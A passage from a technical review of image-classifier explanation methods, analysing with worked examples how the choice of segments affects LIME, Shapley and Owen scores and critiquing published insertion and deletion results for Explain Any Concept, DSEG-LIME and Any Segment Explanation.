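The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The segment's total score is *IS*ᵢ + *DS*ᵢ, and the explanation shows the segment with the highest total.

Each segment requires two classifier runs, and the full and blank images require one each, so 21 segments take 44 runs. No step after the segmentation is random, so the same segments always get the same scores. Hasić reports an average of 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 60 seconds for Explain Any Concept. Knab and colleagues measured 327 seconds for Explain Any Concept when explaining a ResNet, and 8 seconds for DSEG-LIME. Reported times for Explain Any Concept include 60, 245 and 327 seconds, so a timing from one setup is a poor guide to the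 time needed in another. The ranking is clearer, since Explain Any Concept was much the slowest in both comparisons.

The insertion score is what a unit adds when it appears first, and the deletion score is what it adds when it appears last. The Shapley value averages what the unit adds at every position in the order, with a weight of 1/*d* for each position when there are *d* units. With two units, first and last are the only positions, so Any Segment Explanation's total is twice the Shapley value. With 21 units, the total leaves out 19 of the 21 positions.

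The following table shows the scores for four imaginary classifiers that output either 0.9 or 0. Each number is the score of one of the units mentioned, and the LIME column assumes many copies with nearly equal weights.

| The output is 0.9 if these are visible | Insertion | Deletion | Any Segment Explanation | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dogs | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
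| Both a rider and a horse | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Any of three dogs | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| At least two of three wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The wheels are the most serious case for Any Segment Explanation. One wheel alone is not enough for the classifier, but removing any one of the three does not change its output, so all three score zero even though together they produce the entire output. An unrelated segment with a tiny effect would then rank first.

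Adding the insertion and deletion scores together also hides useful information. The dogs in the first row and the rider and horse in the second get the same total for opposite reasons. Either dog is sufficient but neither is necessary, while the rider and horse are both necessary but neither is sufficient. The Shapley value and LIME don't distinguish the two cases either. Reporting the two scores separately would distinguish them without extra computation.

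LIME and Shapley values differ in the third and fourth rows. The Shapley values always sum to 0.9, but the LIME scores sum to 0.675 for the three dogs and 1.35 for the three wheels. With equal weights, LIME counts every subset of the other units equally, and game theorists call the resulting score the Banzhaf value. Most subsets contain about half the units, so LIME gives higher scores to units that matter when about half the image is visible.

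Hasić acknowledges that Any Segment Explanation ignores how concepts depend on one another, and proposes a second method, CorrSHAP, to address this. CorrSHAP calculates a correlation between the pixel values of every pair of units. For each unit, it then tests all combinations of only the units whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold. So far it uses superpixels instead of learned segments. On ResNet-50 with Quickshift superpixels, the fastest version took 0.46 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for sampled Shapley values.

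CorrSHAP would probably test two similar-looking dogs together, as the first example requires. But visual similarity is an unreliable guide to which units affect the classifier jointly. A horse and its rider might have uncorrelated pixels, and CorrSHAP would then miss their joint effect.

### The Owen value for units in a tree

Every rule so far has treated the units as a flat list, which causes difficulties if some units contain others. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) applies a flat Shapley calculation to nested shapes, which it takes from a morphological tree of the image instead of from a segmenter. It keeps a pixel visible as long as any active shape contains it, and estimates the Shapley values with Kernel SHAP.

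Under this rule, showing a wheel adds nothing if the car around it is already visible. A shape inside *k* larger shapes can contribute only if it appears before all of them, which happens in 1 out of *k* + 1 random orders. A hubcap inside a wheel inside a car can therefore contribute in only a third of the orders. Its score is low partly because of this nesting, regardless of how much the classifier relies on hubcaps.

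The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen devised for players who belong to teams, uses the nesting. Units in the same group appear consecutively, but the order of the groups and the order of the units within each group are random. As with the Shapley value, a unit's score is the average change in the output when it appears.

Suppose there are *m* groups and unit *i* belongs to group *G*ⱼ, which has *t* units. In the form that Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) give in *ShapBPT*, the Owen value is

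$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq G_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{t\binom{t-1}{|S|}} \big[\, v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S) \,\big]$$

where *M* is the set of group numbers, *H* is a selection of the other groups and *Q*_H contains all the units in those groups. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for the groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for the units within the group. Other groups are always either completely visible or completely hidden.

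Suppose the segmenter divides the first of the two dogs into a head and a body but leaves the second whole, and the output is 0.9 if any of the three units is visible. The ordinary Shapley value is 0.30 for each unit, so the first dog gets 0.60 in total and the second gets 0.30, only because the segmenter divided the first. If the head and body form a group, the Owen value is 0.225 for each of them and 0.45 for the second dog, so each dog gets 0.45 in total, as before the division.

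This holds generally, because the Owen values in a group sum to the Shapley value that the group would have as a single unit. DSEG-LIME, however, fits a new regression to a new set of units at depth 2, so the scores for a car's doors and wheels need not sum to the car's score at depth 1.

The drawback is that interchangeable units in different groups can get different scores. For this classifier, the first dog's head is interchangeable with the whole second dog, but it gets half the score. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that equal treatment should apply only within a group, because neighbouring pixels affect the prediction jointly. A pixel may seem useless as long as its neighbours are visible, even when the whole region is essential.

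They also state that if a group never changes the output, every unit in it scores zero. The Owen value guarantees only that the scores in such a group sum to zero. If an animal's striped flank raises the probability of "zebra" by 0.2 and its head lowers it by 0.2, the two have no overall effect as a group, but the flank scores 0.2 and the head −0.2.

The same idea extends to trees with more levels. For a tree in which every region *T* splits into two parts, *T*₁ and *T*₂, Rashid and colleagues derive a recursive formula. If *i* lies in *T*₁ and *Q* contains the regions that are already visible, then

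$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1)$$

Each step down the tree averages two cases, one with the neighbouring branch hidden and one with it visible. The recursion ends at a single unit, whose contribution is *v*(*Q* ∪ *T*) − *v*(*Q*). With eight units in a balanced tree, this requires 8 comparisons per unit, while the ordinary Shapley value requires 128.

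The total number of classifier outputs falls even more sharply. Splitting a region requires two new outputs and leaves four smaller problems to solve, so a balanced tree with *d* levels of splits requires 2(4^*d* − 1)/3 outputs, besides those for the full and blank images. For 32 units and five levels, that is 682 outputs, compared with more than 4 billion for evaluating every subset. A method could therefore calculate Owen values on the target model without a surrogate.

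### Why SAM's masks do not supply the tree

The Owen value requires a tree in which each region is divided into smaller regions that cover it completely without overlapping. Rashid and colleagues point out that SAM's automatic mode instead returns a flat list of masks, with many overlaps and no record of which masks belong inside others. The list can include both a person and that person's shirt, for example, without linking the two.

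DSEG-LIME's tree restores such links by measuring how much of one mask lies inside another, but it does not meet the requirements of the Owen value. A car may have masks for its wheels and doors but none for its roof and bonnet, so the child masks do not cover the whole car. Computing Owen values would require resolving any partial overlaps between masks, then adding one unit for the rest of the car and another for the parts of the image that no mask covers.

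Rashid and colleagues suggest processing the masks in two stages, but leave this for future work. The first stage would paint the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that a wheel covers part of the car and every painted pixel belongs to one region. The second would merge neighbouring regions step by step, based on how similar they are or whether one mask contained the other, until only the whole image remains. Reversing the order of the merges would give the tree.

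Even then, the tree may not have the two-way splits that keep the calculation small. If 20 objects sit side by side at the top level, scoring them exactly requires running the classifier on about a million combinations. Pairing them up reduces the number of runs, but the choice of pairs affects the scores. If an image contains three whole dogs and any one of them is enough for an output of 0.9, each has a Shapley value of 0.30. If the tree pairs the first two, they get 0.225 each and the third gets 0.45, though all three have the same effect on the output. A segmenter's masks provide a reason to group a wheel with its car, but often no reason to pair one dog with another.

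Zhou and colleagues build their tree from the target model's responses instead. They start with small regions bounded by sharp edges in the image, run the classifier on each region alone, and merge neighbours with similar outputs. They want a region containing a recognisable part, such as a dog's face, to count as a dog itself. To prove that their trees meet this condition, they assume that the output for a merged region is the average of the outputs for its parts. Real classifiers need not behave this way. In the rider and horse example, the output is 0 for each alone and 0.9 for the two together.

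## What follows mathematically from the choice of units

A perturbation method runs the target model only on copies of the image in which each unit is either fully visible or fully hidden, and it gives each unit one number. Some consequences follow from this however good the segmenter is, and they can be shown with simple arithmetic.

### One number per unit

For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui calculated LIME's scores exactly. Suppose the model multiplies the value *ξ*ᵤ of each pixel *u* by a coefficient *λ*ᵤ and adds up the results. If the fill gives that pixel the value *ξ̄*ᵤ, then with many copies the score of unit *J*ⱼ approaches

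$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u \,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

For a linear model, a unit's score is the sum of what its pixels contribute, relative to the fill. A unit with a score of 0.2 might have two halves that contribute 0.1 each, or halves that contribute 0.5 and −0.3. If the halves contribute 0.4 and −0.4, the unit scores 0, the same as a patch of wall that has no effect on the model's output. Nonlinear models have the same problem, because the method always hides both halves together and measures only their combined effect.

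A heatmap drawn from such scores can look more detailed than it is. When ShapBPT does not split a region further, Rashid and colleagues' formula divides the region's contribution equally among its pixels. Suppose a unit covers a dog and contains 5,000 pixels, but the classifier uses only the 100 pixels of the dog's collar. The collar then gets 2% of the unit's credit, and the other 98% goes to pixels that the classifier ignores.

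The equation also shows a weakness in LIME's default fill, the unit's own mean colour. If *λ*ᵤ is the same throughout a unit, the differences from the mean add up to zero, so the score is zero. LIME would then give a lawn a score of zero even if a linear classifier recognised the lawn by its average greenness.

### Merging a dog's head and collar

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.6 if a dog's head, its collar and the grass are all visible, and 0 otherwise. These three units can be revealed in six orders. The output jumps from 0 to 0.6 when the last unit appears, and each unit comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. The two parts of the dog total 0.4, twice as much as the grass.

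Now suppose the segmenter returns the head and collar as a single unit, the dog. Only two orders remain, and the dog and the grass each come last in one of them, so each gets 0.3. This shifts 0.1 from the dog to the grass, although the classifier and the photograph have not changed.

The shift can be much larger. If the segmenter divides the dog into *a* units and the grass into *b*, and the classifier needs all of them, the dog's total is 0.6 × *a*/(*a* + *b*). With nine dog units and one grass unit, the dog gets 0.54 and the grass 0.06. A method that treats every part as a separate unit therefore gives a larger total to whatever the segmenter divides most finely.

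LIME's scores shift in a similar way. If all copies count equally, the dog's two units and the grass each score 0.15. Merging the dog's units leaves its total at 0.30 but doubles the grass's score to 0.30. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) note in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that the Banzhaf value, which LIME approximates here, preserves the total when two units merge but not when larger groups do.

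Tabular data offers a loose parallel. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that merging racial categories shifted importance from race to other features, but the experiment retrained the classifier each time, so its behaviour may have changed too. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which binned numerical values, the predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP attribution changed materially in most cases. Binning changes the numbers the classifier receives, whereas merging two image units leaves the original photograph intact.

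### When merging is harmless

Zheng and colleagues explain these shifts by breaking the output down into joint effects. A joint effect *I*(*S*) is the part of the output that depends on the units in *S* acting together, and the Shapley value divides it equally among them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

In the example there is a single joint effect of 0.6 among three units, so each gets 0.2.

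Merging *m* of the *k* units in a joint effect changes their combined share from *m*/*k* to 1/(*k* − *m* + 1). These fractions are equal only if *m* is 1 or *k*, so totals stay the same if every joint effect either involves just one of the merged parts or lies entirely within the merged unit. Credit can move when a joint effect links two or more merged parts to a unit outside the merger. In the example, *k* is 3 and *m* is 2, so the dog's share falls from two thirds to a half.

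The simplest harmless case is a classifier whose output is the sum of one contribution from the dog and another from the grass. The head and collar can then interact in any way, as long as the interaction doesn't involve the grass. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved a similar result for groups of features in general. They also required the groups to be statistically independent, because their method averages over likely values of the missing features. With a fixed fill, independence is unnecessary. They say their conditions are "rarely met in practical situations", though the totals can also agree when the conditions fail.

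However, the fill has to stay the same, and LIME's default fill changes when units merge. Suppose the output is the average brightness of the collar, which is 0.8, and the head is equally large with a mean brightness of 0.2. As separate units, both score zero, because hiding the collar replaces it with its own mean brightness. When they are merged into a single dog unit, they share a fill of 0.5, so hiding the dog lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.5 and the dog scores 0.3. Merging creates credit that neither part had, even though the model is additive.

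With a fixed fill, merging can move credit in either direction or leave the totals unchanged. The following table shows the Shapley values for four imaginary classifiers before the head and collar merge:

| The output is 0.6 if these are visible | Head | Collar | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, collar and grass | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Collar and grass | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Head and grass | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
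| Grass and either the head or the collar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Merging reduces the number of possible copies from eight to four, and all four classifiers produce identical outputs on those copies. The dog therefore scores 0.30 and the grass 0.30 for every classifier. No scoring rule can distinguish the classifiers, however many samples it uses, even though one ignores the dog's head and another ignores the collar.

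Jullum and colleagues nevertheless defend scoring merged groups directly, because this gives proper Shapley values for the groups, while adding up the parts' scores generally doesn't. They see no gold standard for grouping and suggest that several explanations with different groupings may be informative. With learned segments, an image could be scored once with whole objects and once with their parts. If the fill is fixed and the Shapley values are exact, a difference between an object's score and the total for its parts shows that some joint effect involves regions both inside and outside the object.

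The Owen value avoids such disagreements. In the first row of the table, it would give the head and collar 0.15 each and the grass 0.30, but this split between dog and grass still depends on grouping the head with the collar.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects more broadly that Shapley values suit additive models but are of limited use for others. In one of its examples, each of *d* features gets 1/*d* of the output, whatever the feature's value. Equal division is also a convention in the dog example, because the classifier needs all three parts and nothing in its behaviour makes the grass responsible for exactly a third of the output or exactly half.

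### Merging also changes the local fit

The first classifier in the table shows why local fit is not a neutral way to choose between segmentations. The next table compares that classifier's outputs with the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted to every on/off combination with equal weight.

| Units | Visible units | Number of copies | Classifier's output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
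| Head, collar, grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Head, collar, grass | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head, collar, grass | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Head, collar, grass | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Dog, grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Dog, grass | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Dog, grass | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

R² is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean. With three units the two sums are 0.18 and 0.315, which gives

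$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.18}{0.315} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

With two units they are 0.09 and 0.27, which gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.09}{0.27} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The merged explanation fits considerably better but contains less information. More generally, if the classifier needs all *d* units, R² is *d*/(2^*d* − 1), which falls to 0.27 with four units and 0.01 with ten.

Merging can also worsen the fit. For the classifier that needs the grass and either the head or the collar, R² falls from 0.73 to 0.67. Whether the fit improves or worsens depends on which joint effects the merged unit contains, so R² values from segmentations with different numbers of units are not comparable.

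Knab and colleagues tuned the superpixel algorithms in their comparison to produce about as many segments as SAM. Using the same number of units removes one source of difference, but it does not make R² a measure of fidelity. For the classifier that needs only the collar and the grass, dividing the image into the dog and the grass gives an R² of 0.67. Dividing it into the head alone and the collar joined to the grass gives an R² of 1, because one unit then contains all the evidence. The second segmentation is stranger but fits better, and its explanation no longer shows that the classifier needs the collar and the grass as two separate things.

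On scanned documents, R² can diverge sharply from other measures. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using the boxes around pieces of text as units gave an R² of 0.557 and an insertion score of 0.764. Adding the background as one more unit raised R² to 0.571, the highest value in the study, but lowered the insertion score to 0.179. With the background divided by a grid, R² was 0.244 for a 10-by-10 grid and 0.285 for a 30-by-10 grid, so R² did not fall steadily as the number of units grew.

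Random sampling adds another dependence on the number of units, because with many units nearly every copy has about half of them hidden. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show the effect on a photograph that ResNet50 classifies as a hyena with 99.46% probability. As they increased the number of superpixels from 50 to 200, the outputs on the altered copies became more alike and the scores more uniform. A regression cannot separate the units well if the outputs barely vary. In an extreme case, a classifier responds only when ten particular units are all visible. Each random copy then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any output, and in a sample of 1,000 copies there is about a 38% chance that none do, which makes every score zero.

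R² is still useful for a fixed set of units and copies. A low value means that separate scores describe the model's outputs poorly, and comparing R² for two surrogates on the same copies shows which one reproduces the outputs better.

### The argument from objects to fidelity

Supporters of learned segments argue that units should follow the structures a classifier has learned to recognise. Knab and colleagues reason that if a segment matches the object the model predicts, the method can assign the prediction to one or a few segments, which makes the explanation more precise and reliable. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

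1. Classifiers respond to groups of neighbouring pixels.
2. These groups correspond to objects or their recognisable parts.
3. The segmenter provides a unit for each of these objects or parts.
4. If a unit matches the evidence the classifier uses, its score reflects that evidence.

Classifiers probably respond to groups of pixels, since the filters in a convolutional network combine information from small neighbourhoods, as Zhou and colleagues point out. This supports using regions instead of single pixels, but it also applies to square tiles and superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels too.

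A unit's score also reflects the evidence when the unit matches it, at least for Garreau and Mardaoui's artificial shape detector. But any unit that contains the whole shape scores 1. If the shape were a dog's collar, the unit could be the collar, the whole dog, or the dog with half the lawn. A high score for an object-shaped unit therefore shows that something inside the unit matters, but not that the classifier responds to the object.

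The argument depends most on the premise that the evidence is divided into objects and parts. Rashid and colleagues expect image classifiers to rely on the shape, texture and continuous colour of objects, which is plausible but has to be checked for each classifier. Knab and colleagues say that they do not assume a perfect match between the explanation's domain and the model's, because a local surrogate simplifies the model.

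**Texture.** Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for "elephant" when at least one of ten patches of skin is visible, and 0 otherwise. If the patches are separate units, each has a Shapley value of 0.09, and LIME with equally weighted samples gives each about 0.002. A single elephant unit scores 0.9 under both methods. The learned segment is clearly better at locating the evidence here, because it keeps interchangeable patches together. Its score doesn't show that the outline is irrelevant, though, since a classifier that needed the entire animal would give it the same score.

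Object-shaped units can also give misleading scores when the classifier does rely on outlines, even though they seem best suited to such classifiers. Sokol and Flach note that even with a single fill colour, the edges between hidden and visible segments remain. If the unit is a dog, that edge is the dog's outline, so hiding the dog can leave a dog-shaped grey patch on the lawn. The classifier may still recognise the patch as a dog, and the unit would then get a score near zero. Superpixels are less likely to leave a clean outline, because LIME usually hides some of the dog's superpixels and shows others.

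*MorphoSHAP* includes experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background has a misleading correlation with the type of bird. The argument still applies to a classifier that relies on the water instead of the bird, because a learned segment can reveal this if the segmenter returns the water as a unit separate from everything else.

Some evidence lies at the boundary between regions, such as a shoreline where water meets sand. If the classifier relies on both sides of the boundary being visible, the water and the sand receive equal scores. The explanation then highlights two large areas, but neither score shows that the classifier responds to the line where they meet.

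If a classifier uses only a dog's collar but the segment covers the whole dog, a high score for that segment looks reasonable, so the mistake is hard to notice. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* attributes a similar failure to superpixels that merge a small identification code with the surrounding background. An explanation needs units small enough to isolate such details, and accurate outlines of larger objects do not help.

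One response is to start with large units and split them where necessary. Rashid and colleagues object that LIME's fixed segmentation offers no way to correct a poor division. ShapBPT instead repeatedly splits the region with the highest total score. This method would find a collar that accounts for a dog's high score but, like DSEG-LIME's second round, would probably miss one whose effect cancels out the head's.

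Zheng and colleagues instead propose measuring whether a group of parts acts as a unit. One of their measures, *Q*, compares the joint effects that involve the whole group with all the effects that involve any part of it, and ranges from 0 to 1. In a test on film reviews with the language model BERT, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425. The same measure could be applied to a dog's mask by dividing the mask into smaller patches, though the number of patch combinations doubles with every extra patch.

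For the classifier that needs the head, the collar and the grass, *Q* for the head and collar is 1 because the classifier always uses them together, yet merging them moved credit to the grass. For the classifier that uses only the collar and the grass, *Q* is 0, although merging the head and collar leaves the dog's total unchanged. A segmentation can therefore group parts that belong together but fail to preserve their total score, or the reverse.

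## Deletion and insertion results reported for new methods

Most of the evidence that learned segments improve fidelity comes from deletion and insertion tests that the methods' inventors ran. These tests hide or reveal whole units in order of their scores, so changing the units changes the test as well as the explanation.

### Explain Any Concept

Sun and colleagues tested Explain Any Concept on ResNet-50, with images from ImageNet and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For the baselines, they scored SLIC superpixels of each image. On ImageNet, Explain Any Concept had an insertion area of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for LIME, and a deletion area of 0.238, compared with 0.253. On COCO, its insertion area was 0.834, compared with 0.790 for LIME, and its deletion area was 0.166, compared with 0.173.

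The advantage is clear on insertion and small on deletion. On ImageNet, the insertion lead over the best baseline, LIME, is 0.068. The paper's text gives 0.082, which is the lead over DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network. The published standard deviations measure variation between repeated runs of each method, not between images. They are all below 0.003, so random sampling had little effect.

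Explain Any Concept uses SAM segments where LIME uses superpixels, and its surrogate reuses the target model's final layer. Isolating the effect of the segments would require running the same surrogate on superpixels, which the paper does not do. Its closest comparison keeps the segments but uses an ordinary linear surrogate. This version reached an insertion area of 0.781 on ImageNet, compared with 0.766 for LIME on superpixels, and 0.749 on COCO, compared with 0.790 for LIME. Taken at face value, these results mean that the segments helped a little on ImageNet and hurt on COCO, and that most of Explain Any Concept's lead over LIME came from the surrogate.

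However, these figures come from two experiments with inconsistent results. Explain Any Concept's deletion area on ImageNet is 0.238 in the main comparison and 0.125 in the experiment with the linear surrogate. The two experiments may have used different images, so differences of a few hundredths between their results mean little.

The superpixel baselines also vary a great deal between papers. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Kernel SHAP on SLIC superpixels reached an insertion area of 0.645. Hasić also calculated Shapley values with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using random sampling, and got 0.807 for SLIC superpixels and 0.823 for Quickshift superpixels. The deletion areas were 0.238 and 0.242, nearly the same as Explain Any Concept's. Explain Any Concept's insertion lead over superpixel Shapley values is therefore 0.189 with Sun and colleagues' baseline, but 0.011 to 0.027 with Hasić's.

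Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even for the same method and classifier, because they depend on the test procedure. For LIME on ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported an area under the deletion curve of 0.122, while Sun and colleagues reported 0.253.

### How one large unit changes the curve

Suppose a dog covers 30% of a photograph, and a classifier outputs 0.9 when the whole dog is visible and 0 otherwise. One method divides the photograph into ten units, one of which is the dog. Another divides it into ten equal units, three of which make up the dog. Both methods rank the dog first, so neither ranking can be improved. The table gives the areas under the curves, calculated by joining the measured points with straight lines.

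| Test | Horizontal axis | Dog as one unit | Dog as three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | Number of units | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Insertion | Image area | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Number of units | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Deletion | Image area | 0.135 | 0.045 |

If the axis counts units, the whole dog appears after one step instead of three. If the axis measures area, both curves reach 0.9 when 30% of the image is visible. The single unit still gets a better insertion score because its curve is drawn as a straight line from zero to that point, and the area under the line counts even though nobody measured the output in between. Drawing a straight line between measurements also makes the single unit's deletion score worse.

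Sun and colleagues insert and delete whole concepts. If they space these steps evenly, their curves correspond to the rows that count units, where a large object raises the insertion score and doesn't affect the deletion score. Their results show a similar pattern, with a clear lead on insertion and a small one on deletion. Unit size is a possible cause of the lead, though this pattern doesn't prove it. It can't be ruled out because the main paper doesn't report how many superpixels or SAM concepts were used.

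A rule that always revealed the largest central object first, without using the classifier, would also score 0.855 in this example. None of the main comparisons for Explain Any Concept, DSEG-LIME or Any Segment Explanation includes such a baseline. Running one would take little compute and would show how much of a score comes from the units alone.

### DSEG-LIME with equal numbers of units

Knab and colleagues matched the number of units across algorithms. They removed the highlighted units, at most three per image, and counted how many of the 100 photographs changed class. In a second test, the preservation check, they kept only the highlighted units and counted how many photographs stayed in the same class. They also measured the share of the image that the explanation covered.

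The table shows the results for EfficientNetB4 with plain LIME scoring. Felzenszwalb's algorithm and Watershed are two further superpixel methods.

| Units | Class changed after removal | Class preserved | Area of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | 72 | 77 | 17% |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 12% |

On removal, DSEG-LIME beat the best superpixel algorithm by 28 photographs, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. On preservation, Watershed led DSEG-LIME by two photographs, which is well within chance. DSEG-LIME was therefore much better at finding regions that the classifier needed, but about equally good at finding regions that were enough on their own. The tie on preservation depends on what replaces the hidden units. In a variant of that check with a different background, DSEG-LIME succeeded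 on 63 photographs, compared with 19 to 36 for the superpixel algorithms.

DSEG-LIME's explanations cover about 40% more of the image than those of the three algorithms at 12%. Removing more pixels should change more predictions, but area alone does not explain the result, because SLIC's explanations cover more of the image than Watershed's and removing them changed fewer predictions.

The limit of three units may matter more. With about 21 units per image, the average unit covers just under 5% of the image, so three superpixels of similar size cover about 14%. They cannot cover a dog that fills 40% of the photograph, but a single learned segment can. The reported areas are averages over 100 photographs and could hide many such cases. A fairer test would remove the same number of pixels from a given photograph under both methods, adding superpixels in order of score until they matched the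 area of the learned segments.

Knab and colleagues also tested whether explanations of EfficientNetB4 carried over to a second classifier, EfficientNetB3. Removing the highlighted units changed EfficientNetB3's prediction in 69 cases with DSEG-LIME and in 39 to 49 cases with superpixels. They consider this an advantage of DSEG-LIME because its explanations contain information that another model can use. But an explanation that outlined the main object would pass this test with almost any competent classifier, even if the two classifiers relied on different parts of the object, so passing is weak evidence that the explanation reflects EfficientNetB4 in particular.

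In the incremental deletion test, Knab and colleagues removed units one at a time, highest scores first, and stopped when the predicted class changed. They calculated the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. With plain LIME, DSEG-LIME scored 1.12, worse than SLIC's 0.81 and Watershed's 0.79 but better than Quickshift's 1.57 and Felzenszwalb's 1.49. With three modified versions of LIME, DSEG-LIME scored 0.44 to 0.50, the best results in the comparison.

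A probability is never above 1, so an area of 1.12 is possible only if the horizontal axis runs beyond 1, presumably because it counts steps. Counting steps gives methods with large units a lower, and therefore better, deletion score. Suppose the confidence stays at 0.8 until the whole dog is gone and then drops to 0. If the dog is one unit, the area is 0.4. If it is three units, the area is 2.0, although both methods hide the same pixels.

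The difference between plain LIME and its variants is harder to explain. All four versions use the same segments, and they gave nearly identical results with the superpixel algorithms, such as 0.81 or 0.82 for SLIC. With DSEG-LIME, however, plain LIME's score was about twice as bad as the variants' on EfficientNetB4. The gap was similar on a vision transformer (1.00 against 0.46 to 0.51) and smaller on ResNet-101 (0.59 against 0.32 to 0.36). LIME's weighting of the copies can't fully explain this, because the weighting depends on the number of units, and SLIC had about the same number. Readers should find out where the difference comes from before relying on the better figures.

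**Other classifiers.** The advantage on the removal test was largest for EfficientNetB4, the classifier in the main results. With plain LIME scoring, the numbers of changed predictions were as follows:

| Target model | DSEG-LIME | SLIC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 33 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-384) | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| ConvNext-Tiny | 67 | 64 | 3 |

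DSEG-LIME and SLIC tied at 66 on ConvNext with one of the modified versions of LIME. On ResNet-101 with plain LIME, DSEG-LIME preserved the class more often than SLIC (48 against 42), but it did so less often with two of the three modified versions. Knab and colleagues attribute the weaker results on ResNet to its small input size. That explanation doesn't fit the removal test well, since the vision transformer takes larger images than ResNet and showed a smaller difference. The team reused the EfficientNetB4 settings for the other classifiers without retuning them, which may have affected DSEG-LIME and the superpixels differently.

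### Any Segment Explanation and its scoring rule

Hasić reports higher scores for the new method than for Explain Any Concept and LIME, on 10,000 random ImageNet images and four classifiers. The figures for those two methods come from Sun and colleagues, and Hasić used the same random seed to select the images. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, which used sampled Shapley values on Quickshift superpixels. Each cell gives the insertion area, then the deletion area.

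| Target model | LIME, superpixels | Explain Any Concept | Any Segment Explanation | Shapley values, superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.766 / 0.253 | 0.834 / 0.238 | 0.911 / 0.090 | 0.823 / 0.242 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.506 / 0.068 | 0.736 / 0.066 | 0.780 / 0.026 | 0.616 / 0.080 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.613 / 0.073 | 0.747 / 0.060 | 0.907 / 0.066 | 0.809 / 0.209 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.762 / 0.193 | 0.896 / 0.173 | 0.899 / 0.062 | 0.818 / 0.169 |

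Any Segment Explanation has the best result in every test except deletion with MobileNet-v2, where Explain Any Concept does better. The paper nevertheless describes Any Segment Explanation as ahead for all models on both tests. On ViT-B/16, its insertion lead over Explain Any Concept is only 0.003. The two experiments seem to have differed in more than their units, because the superpixel deletion area for MobileNet-v2, 0.209, is about three times as high as any other in that row.

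Any Segment Explanation starts with an advantage in these tests because it selects the segment with the highest sum of insertion and deletion scores. If the fill is the same, the first steps of the insertion and deletion tests measure that segment's two scores, so it has the largest combined effect on the first steps of the two curves.

The rule is closely related to a family of methods that search for rankings with good insertion and deletion curves. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, describe an objective that these methods maximise. It combines the output when only a set of regions is visible with 1 minus the output when that set is hidden. With equal weights, the objective for a single region *i* is

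$$F(i) = \tfrac{1}{2} f(\text{only } i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - f(\text{all but } i)\big]$$

and Any Segment Explanation's total score works out as

$$IS_i + DS_i = 2F(i) + f(x) - f(b) - 1$$

where *x* is the full image and *b* the blank one. The last three terms are the same for every segment, so both formulas produce the same ranking.

A rule that measures what the test measures is the natural choice if fidelity simply means having a large effect when hidden or shown. But a high score on the test is then no longer independent evidence, and it cannot show that the segments themselves are responsible for the score. Showing that would require a comparison with the same rule applied to superpixels, and this comparison is missing.

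The rule also doesn't penalize larger segments. Suppose SAM returns one mask for a dog and another for the dog and the sofa it is lying on. If the classifier responds only to the dog, both masks get the same score. If the sofa adds even slightly to the output, the larger mask scores higher. Hasić does not report how much of the image the highest-scoring segments cover.

### Superpixels chosen to score well on insertion

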